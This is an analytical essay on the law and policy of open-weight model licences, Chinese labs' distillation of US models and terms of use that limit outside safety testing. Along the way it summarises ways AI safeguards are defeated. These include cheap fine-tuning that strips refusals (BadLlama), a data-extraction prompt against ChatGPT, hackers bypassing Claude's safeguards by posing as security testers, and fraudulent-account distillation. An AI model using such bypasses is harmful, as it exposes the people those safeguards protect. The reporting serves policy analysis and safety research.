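If copyright does not protect the weights, a developer has to prove that the user agreed to the terms. This is easy to prove when people download Llama directly from Meta, because they have to click to accept the licence. It is much harder for copies from elsewhere, because users regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no reasonable chance to notice. Including a licence file with the weights helps, which may be why Meta requires everyone who shares Llama to do so. But if someone breaches the licence by removing the file, Meta has no agreement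 with the next person who receives the copy.

A user who did agree to the licence can still argue that copyright law preempts the contract claim. Courts usually ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. The Seventh Circuit treats the agreement itself as that element, so it nearly always enforces the contract.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, in a case that the lyrics website Genius brought against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the songs, but its terms of use banned copying. The court threw out the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which is a matter for copyright law. A developer that has no copyright in its weights but forbids people to copy them except on its terms is in a similar position.

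Judge Alsup, who later decided the Anthropic case, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in 2024. X, the social network, had sued Bright Data, which scraped public posts. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test known as conflict preemption. He concluded that X wanted "its own private copyright system" for posts it didn't own. He contrasted X's terms, which bound hundreds of millions of people, with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

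Some licence terms are more likely to be enforced than others. Henderson and Lemley expect the first terms courts preempt to be those that restrict copying and competition, such as Llama 2's ban on using it to improve other models. They see similar problems with rules on naming derivatives. Moonshot's demand for a separate agreement is more likely to hold up if it leads to a negotiated contract with a payment, since courts often enforce promises to pay. Responsible-use terms also have a fair chance, because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects them from harm rather than controlling who may copy a file. So the terms that matter most for safety may also be the most enforceable, but only against people who agreed to them.

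In 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Developers have little to gain from such suits. Damages are hard to prove because the model was free, and a win could help websites enforce their own terms against developers that scraped their text. A loss could show other users that the licence is unenforceable.

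Public authorities have had less trouble finding a legal basis. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made fake nude pictures of real people, some of them with modified open-source models. The case relied on California's unfair competition law, so it didn't matter who owned the models or what their licences prohibited. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach and want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, because private terms can also deter honest researchers and shut out competitors.

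California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to include a licence term obliging licensees to keep the feature that marks content as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation could work for a hosted service, but if the licensee has downloaded the weights, it changes at most their legal position and does not stop the model from running.

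Companies with legal departments take licences seriously, even those not yet tested in court. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, calls the licence the threshold issue for businesses that want to use open-weight models. For a large company, complying usually costs little compared with the risk of becoming the test case.

### One model in three hands

DeepSeek made one of its best-known small models by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on answers from its R1 model. Chae and colleagues note that such models carry both DeepSeek's MIT licence and the base model's terms. DeepSeek could give away its own contribution but not any rights Meta held.

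Meta's licence requires the model's name to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Meta does not seem to have objected.

Suppose a start-up called Cedar downloads DeepSeek's version of Llama from Hugging Face, where the page describes it as MIT-licensed and mentions Llama's terms further down. Cedar fine-tunes the model on medical questions and uploads it as Cedar-Med, with an MIT label and no mention of Meta. A clinic then downloads Cedar-Med to draft letters to patients.

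| Holder | If Meta has copyright in the weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Needs Meta's permission and must follow the Llama licence | Bound by contract if it accepted Meta's terms, except for any terms that copyright law preempts |
| Cedar | Must follow the Llama licence and keep DeepSeek's MIT notice | Bound to Meta only if the notice on the page was enough to form a contract |
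| The clinic | Must follow Meta's use policy, even though it has never seen it | Has no contract with Meta |

If copyright protects the weights, the clinic could be liable for infringement, because an honest mistake is no defence. It could check where Cedar got the model, as Cooley advises for weights that come through an intermediary. If copyright does not protect the weights, Meta's control weakens at each step and disappears by the third, where Meta is also least likely to know that anybody is using its model.

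Hosted versions are easier to control. If the clinic instead used Cedar-Med through a cloud company, that company could monitor requests and close the clinic's account. The largest hosts also need to stay on good terms with developers whose future models they want to offer. Moonshot could use the separate agreements it requires for Kimi K3 to demand safeguards from these hosts, even if copyright law gave it no rights.

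### Weights that nobody can recall

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had adapted Llama 2 for military use. Their model, ChatBIT, answered questions about military matters and helped process intelligence. Meta's policy banned military use, but the company could only say that the researchers had acted without permission. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case to show how little licence terms restrain people who already have the weights.

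ChatBIT is better evidence that Meta's licence was poorly enforced than that Llama was dangerous. The researchers used a 13-billion-weight model that was already outdated and trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and the Chinese military could have started from a Chinese model instead. Days after the news of ChatBIT, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, so its ban on military use now depended on the country.

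The safeguards that developers train into an open-weight model are not much harder to remove than its licence file. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 so that it stopped refusing harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for harmless purposes. The developer of a closed model can quickly fix such a problem for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

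The hardware needed to run a large model limits who can misuse it, but less than it used to. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it planned to publish the weights, and found strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. Those tests do not show how the model behaves after someone deliberately retrains it.

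How much this matters depends on how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Closed models now lead by some months. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December. A company that keeps a dangerous capability behind a paid service therefore delays its spread by months rather than years. That delay is still valuable if defenders use it, for example to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers get a similar model.

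American licences have little effect on this timetable, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The two releases cut the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models roughly in half. If Meta tightened its terms, users who disliked them could switch to a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

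A developer can also make a model less dangerous before anyone downloads it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Filtering the data affects every user and does not depend on a licence or a court. But the filtered model still scored far above the previous model's 33 per cent, so its release spread a good deal of hacking ability.

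Filtering may work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. This barely reduced the models' general abilities. The models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, far more than models with ordinary safeguards did. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Hacking is probably harder to filter out, because it draws on the same programming skills that customers want. The models in the study were also small, and a more capable one might infer some of the missing knowledge.

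### What researchers and competitors gain

Much of the evidence in this debate exists only because developers published weights. Lemley and his colleagues could read Llama's token probabilities, which let them measure how much of *Harry Potter* it had memorised. *BadLlama* used published weights to test how easily safeguards can be removed. Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see which behaviours persist, and repeat an experiment years later on the same file. With a closed model, as Tan and colleagues point out, outsiders often can't verify which version they are testing, and the provider can withdraw their access.

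Weights alone do not explain why a model behaves as it does. A researcher who finds that Llama gives dangerous advice can't trace it to particular documents without the training data, which Meta does not publish. Fully open models like Olmo are better for this kind of research but less capable. Tan and colleagues also argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because testing and monitoring need steady funding that small organisations lack.

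Open models benefit both competitors and customers. Cursor got a strong coding model without paying for the pretraining, and hosting companies could sell Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot released it. Customers can keep confidential data on their own machines and change hosts if the price rises. These benefits depend on a few rich companies continuing to release models, and Tan and colleagues note that Meta could stop at any time or attach harsher terms to its next one.

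A court ruling that nobody owns weights would remove most of the licence conditions on existing open-weight models, but it might also reduce the number of new ones. Moonshot uses its licence to seek a share of what large hosts earn from its models. If it couldn't, it would have more reason to keep the weights of its next Kimi model private. That would slow proliferation but leave outside researchers with older models to study. DeepSeek, which published R1 without asking hosts for anything, would have less reason to stop releasing weights.

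Open-weight developers have less financial reason to pay for safety work than closed ones do. They pay for testing before release, but much of the benefit goes to hosts and users who never signed anything with them. Concern for reputation partly makes up for this, particularly at a company like Meta that has other products to protect. A host can earn income by selling the model, but under an MIT licence its only obligation to the developer is to include a copyright notice.

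## Outputs: the dispute over Chinese companies' distillation of US models

Developers of closed models can keep their weights private, but they have to sell access to the models' outputs. A competitor that collects enough outputs can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. American AI companies and the US government accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on an enormous scale. The accused companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone could end up able to download a model with capabilities that Anthropic or OpenAI charges for.

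### What Anthropic and the US government allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the three companies gained access through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, and that the companies concentrated on what Claude does best, such as coding and using software tools.

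Anthropic says it used details of the requests to trace some to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release. Anthropic did not publish the records behind these claims, so outsiders can't check them, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

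In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused the same companies and three more. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), covers campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about them.

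| Company | Exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, February) | Use of American models (advisory, September) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Trained R1 and V3 on answers from all four model families |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Not named | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' coding and customer service |
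| StepFun | Not named | Used Claude and GPT models for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after DeepSeek released R1 that January. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under Apache 2.0, so Moonshot hardly needed permission to train on its answers.

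These slips make the advisory less reliable on details, but there is good independent evidence that Chinese developers train on American outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explained how they turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The researchers published this under their own names, so they evidently didn't regard it as theft. The papers do not show who ran the false accounts.

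The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of running a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment on that accusation, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

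Chinese officials responded on the industry's behalf at a meeting in Chengdu in July, telling American officials that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

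### How much distillation contributes

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence that the companies badly wanted the data but doesn't establish how much their models improved.

If each exchange with Claude produced roughly 750 tokens, an assumed length for an ordinary answer, DeepSeek collected about 110 million tokens and MiniMax about 10 billion. MiniMax's total would be far too little to train a model from scratch, at less than 0.2 per cent of the text in Olmo 3's main training run. But its 13 million answers are plenty to teach an existing model a skill, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 to raise Llama 3.1 8B from 10 to 50 per cent on a mathematics test. The real totals could be much higher, because a single coding exchange may produce many thousands of tokens.

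Experiments have given mixed results on how much a model gains from imitating another. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they barely improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. The researchers concluded that a developer gains more from a better base model than from more imitation.

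DeepSeek got a much better result from distillation in 2025, using answers that included the teacher model's step-by-step reasoning. It compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes, brought the model to 47 per cent on a competition mathematics test, while distillation from R1 brought it to 73 per cent. However, R1 itself had to learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek noted that going beyond the best existing models would still require large-scale reinforcement learning.

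Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that many people in Washington overrate distillation. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's changes to reinforcement learning, and points out that Moonshot developed its own method of running many AI agents together. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters something similar, while a US official called distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Settling the question would take a comparison of the same model trained with and without American outputs, and neither side has published one. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

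The effects of American companies' countermeasures give some evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. It missed the date partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account, but it comes from someone familiar with the company, not from an American rival. That same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. Distillation probably saves these companies months of work on skills such as coding, so losing it would slow them down but not stop them.

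### What an American developer could sue for

No American developer appears to have sued any of the six companies over distillation. A developer that sued could bring four main claims, of which copyright is the weakest.

To claim copyright infringement, Anthropic would have to own a copyright in Claude's answers, which have no human author. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, adds that distillation copies how a model behaves, and copyright doesn't protect systems or methods. He compares the distiller to a student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and builds a course from them. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, considers whether Anthropic could instead claim its training data as a compilation. Anthropic probably couldn't, because collecting whatever is on the web is hardly a creative selection, most of the texts belong to other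 people, and Claude's answers don't reveal which ones Anthropic chose. Henderson and Lemley note that several providers also disclaim ownership of the outputs or assign it to the user.

If a court found that copyright protected a model's outputs, the distiller would argue fair use. That defence would be less convincing than Anthropic's was in the book case, because Ross lost its appeal after using Westlaw's headnotes to build a competing product, much as a distiller uses a model's outputs.

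Breach of contract is the most natural claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models. The developer would have to prove that the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Someone who opens an account under a false name still accepts the terms, but a lab that buys a set of outputs from a reseller may never have seen them. The defendant would also argue copyright preemption, which Henderson and Lemley think is most likely to defeat bans on competition. They point out that the companies imposing these bans trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

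Even if Anthropic won, it would have difficulty proving damages. MiniMax's estimated 10 billion tokens would cost about $150,000 at $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Claude Sonnet 4, and the resellers presumably paid for at least some of them. Anthropic's main loss is the customers who later chose MiniMax because its model had learned from Claude. To count them, a court would need to know how much the distillation had improved MiniMax's model. A fraud claim over the false accounts would be easier to defend against preemption, because it rests on a lie rather than on copying, but Anthropic would still have to quantify its loss.

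For a trade secret claim, the developer must show that the distiller obtained secret information by improper means. But a distiller gets only answers that any paying customer can see, never the weights, and it can argue that it is reverse engineering the model. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, explains that a developer might reply that the secret is everything the model learned in training, which the developer deliberately released only in controlled amounts. The developer might also argue that a customer who promised not to train on the answers differs from an ordinary reverse engineer.

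Developers' best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. It compared the bot to the aerial photography that DuPont's rivals had used against its unfinished factory. Tishler thinks a court could easily treat distillation the same way. But the two cases are less alike than that suggests. Compulife's quotes came straight out of its secret database, so the bot was copying the database piece by piece, whereas a student model ends up with different weights that only approximate what the teacher can do.

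A distiller could also say that it used Claude's answers only to check its own model. Both checking and training involve large numbers of structured questions, so the developer might need the defendant's internal records to tell them apart, as xAI did in its case against OpenAI.

If a court accepted the trade secret theory, the ruling would affect many more companies than the six. The US government has publicly accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with data taken from Claude, so an American start-up that builds on K3 would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to suspect a theft.

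The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken it because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers is in a similar position. A lab that keeps using the service after the developer has banned it is at greater legal risk. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. But the Act mainly compensates for the cost of dealing with an intrusion, such as investigating it, and not for the value of what the intruder learned.

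The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that neither this Act nor trade secret law is likely to be enough against campaigns of this size. Lawsuits also face practical obstacles. A California court can order Moonshot to pay, but there may be few assets to seize. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is easier to reach. Any defendant could demand records of how the plaintiff trained its own models.

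The Chinese companies' location explains only part of the reluctance to sue. In 2026 Elon Musk, xAI's owner, admitted in court that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other companies' AI to validate one's own. xAI is an American company, yet OpenAI does not appear to have sued it over the distillation, even after this admission.

### Whether safeguards carry over

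Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards, so dangerous skills spread without them. Its February account doesn't include an experiment, but the reasoning is plausible because a student model learns from the answers in its training set. If those answers are about coding, few will be refusals, and the distiller can delete any that are.

The student model may even lose safeguards it already had. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary questions and an OpenAI model's answers to them. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3 to 16 per cent, although nobody had tried to make it less safe.

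A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. Kimi is therefore unlikely to absorb Claude's caution or its faults this way.

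Tests of Chinese models are consistent with Anthropic's claim but don't prove it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models using a common technique for bypassing safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. But DeepSeek decides how much safety training its models get, and a developer that never distilled anything could neglect it just as much. A distiller can also do its own safety work, as Moonshot did when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

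Whether a distilled open-weight model inherits its teacher's safeguards matters less than Anthropic suggests, because users can cheaply remove them anyway. The skills it inherits matter more. Anthropic blocks requests for help with biological weapons, so a distiller can't easily collect such answers, and most of its model's capability in that area has to come from elsewhere. But Anthropic can't block ordinary programming questions, and a model that learns from Claude how to find and fix software flaws also gains much of what an attacker needs.

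### What copying does to the return on safety work

CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) quotes Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, as saying that rivals can copy American models for "5 to 10%" of the cost of developing them. That could affect spending on safety. In a hypothetical case, a lab, Dogwood, spends $1.5 billion to train a model and $100 million to test it and build safeguards. Its rival, Elm, spends $150 million distilling Dogwood's model and nothing on safety.

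Elm and Dogwood pay the same to serve a customer. Elm sells cheaply and keeps $2 per million tokens after serving costs. Dogwood has to cut its margin from $5 to $4 and still loses a quarter of its sales to Elm.

| Dogwood's accounts | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 400 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Margin per million tokens | $5 | $4 |
| Income after serving costs | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
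| Training | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Safety work | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Profit or loss | $0.4 billion profit | $0.4 billion loss |

Copying costs Dogwood $800 million. Elm takes in $200 million of that, and customers save the other $600 million through lower prices. Even if Dogwood cut its safety work, it would still lose $300 million. If it expects this, it won't train the model. A legal right to stop Elm would let Dogwood cover its costs, including the safety work, but it's not clear that the public would be any safer, because without that right there would be no model to misuse and nothing for Elm to copy.

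Now suppose Dogwood has other income and will train the model regardless. Its safety budget then depends on who benefits from the safety work. If banks and hospitals insist on a well-tested model, and their business makes up 8 per cent of Dogwood's income, safety work brings in $160 million if Elm doesn't copy the model and $96 million if it does. The work costs $100 million, so Dogwood would pay for it only if stronger legal rights protected it from Elm's copying.

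Other safety work protects people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. This work earns Dogwood nothing, whether or not Elm is in the market, unless Dogwood fears lawsuits or a scandal. Without that fear, stronger rights would add $800 million to Dogwood's profit without increasing its safety budget. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is mostly this kind of work, so there is little reason to expect a right against distillation to pay for it. Lawmakers could attach a condition to the right, for example by protecting only developers that meet a testing standard. They could also require every company that sells a model, including Elm, to run the same tests.

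A liability rule would let Elm copy but require it to pay. Among other reforms, Guan proposes a levy and a short period of compulsory licensing for companies that commercially clone protected weights, while allowing people to reverse-engineer publicly available outputs in good faith. If a levy applied to Elm, it could not fully compensate Dogwood, because Elm takes in only $200 million and most of what Dogwood lost has gone to its customers.

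George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, told CyberScoop that every month of delay for China is a month to build safeguards. Developers could also use that time to work on their next model.

### The charge that Washington contradicts itself

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department argued in the *New York Times* case that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, the NSA, CISA and FBI condemned Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that the US government can't consistently hold both positions. Copyright law makes them even harder to reconcile, because the *Times* owns the copyright in its articles, while Anthropic almost certainly has none in Claude's answers.

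Fedasiuk had already offered the best reply in August. He accepts distillation as a normal method that every lab uses, and wants sanctions only for "industrial-scale fraud". American law already makes a similar distinction. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over how it acquired books, not over training on them. On that view, Moonshot may learn from Claude's answers as long as it doesn't lie to get them.

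The reply works for false accounts, but Congress's main bill on distillation covers more than fraud. In April, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, its definition of a "model extraction attack" includes taking a closed model's capabilities in any of three ways: using false credentials, getting around access controls, or breaking terms of use that forbid training on the outputs. A company that used its real name and paid its bills could therefore count as an attacker if it broke those terms. News sites also have terms against scraping, but no one in Washington proposes to sanction OpenAI for ignoring them.

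The bill would give developers more protection than any court has. It would protect developers' terms of use, which they write themselves and which judges might refuse to enforce. It would also let officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, so they would not need the customer's internal records, which plaintiffs lack. The definition of an "entity of concern" covers any foreign company that carries out such an attack, so it could include a French start-up as well as a Chinese one, but not xAI, which is American.

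Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The president could also freeze their American assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), and Huizenga later offered the text as an amendment to another bill. It doesn't appear to have become law. Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

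The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and Whitesides announced in October, is much milder than H.R. 8283 because it would not punish anybody. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers depend on.

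The US government has threatened sanctions but has not imposed them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility in July, after officials reported finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. By mid-October the United States had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

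The US government has instead targeted access to computing power. On 19 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule applies whether or not a company has used distillation. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it completely loses access to those chips overseas.

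## Terms of use for closed models: outside safety testing and military use

The terms of use that forbid customers to train rival models also forbid them to use a model for purposes such as fraud, weapons or mass surveillance. A provider that catches a customer breaking these rules can close the account the same day without going to court, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore its licence. But safety researchers accept the same terms as other customers, and some of their experiments look like misuse.

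### Testing without permission

To test whether a chatbot will help someone make nerve gas, a researcher has to ask it for that help and, if it refuses, try to get around the refusal. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures or reverse engineering its models. Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking (tricking a model into producing harmful answers) without the company's prior authorisation. A researcher who violates these terms breaks a contract, and the company could close the account, sue or, in some cases, bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

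AI companies do not appear to have sued anyone for testing a model in good faith, but some have closed testers' accounts. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney had reproduced scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

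A provider can also treat attempts to trigger a newly discovered flaw as a breach of its terms. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat the word "poem" forever, eventually printed text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT was answering similar requests with a warning that they might violate OpenAI's terms. Blocking the requests protected the people whose details the model had memorised, but it also made it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem.

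### The safe harbour proposals

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that companies not be the only judges of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

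The legal promise would require little of a company, since companies rarely if ever sue researchers. The technical promise would require more, because the company would have to keep serving people whose requests look like a criminal's. It also matters more to researchers, who may lose months of work if the company closes their account halfway through an experiment. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer an independent appeal.

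Both promises would bind only the company. A publisher could still object to an experiment like the one in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Claude to reproduce most of a *Harry Potter* novel. Prosecutors could also still bring charges. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told them not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

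A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers how researchers report the flaws they find. Software companies have long had standard ways of receiving reports about security flaws, but someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. The same trick also often works on several companies' models, so telling one company leaves the others exposed. The paper proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and offer legal protection, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected company. These measures could make testing more useful even if companies never agreed on a safe harbour, though researchers are unlikely to report a flaw if doing so means admitting to a breach of contract.

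### The Copyright Office's refusal

Some researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, grants exemptions for particular uses. One exemption already covered good-faith security research. To get a new one, petitioners must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the ban is harming lawful uses or probably will (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

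Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their findings and methods. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), opponents replied that the petitioners had not proved their case, which included showing that the research would not infringe copyright. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms policy, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

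Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She agreed that research into the trustworthiness of AI systems was important, but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue. Her main reason was that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201, as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

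She was largely right about the cause. An exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from banning Southen, because a company doesn't need copyright law to close an account. But it would have removed one legal threat with almost no harm to the companies, which could still have enforced their terms. Researchers can try again in the next round, due in 2027, and would have a better chance if they could point to someone who abandoned a study because of section 1201.

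### Why companies want to choose their testers

Companies do let some outsiders test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give selected researchers free use of their models. Both have also paid for jailbreaks, and in 2025 each offered up to $25,000 for a single method that reliably defeated its safeguards on biological weapons. Participants had to apply or be on an approved list, and OpenAI made its participants sign a confidentiality agreement. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

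The case for this gatekeeping is that a company can't tell a researcher from an attacker by reading their requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. If Anthropic had promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be a tester, it would have had to hesitate before closing those accounts. Companies also worry that researchers will publish working jailbreaks before anyone can fix them.

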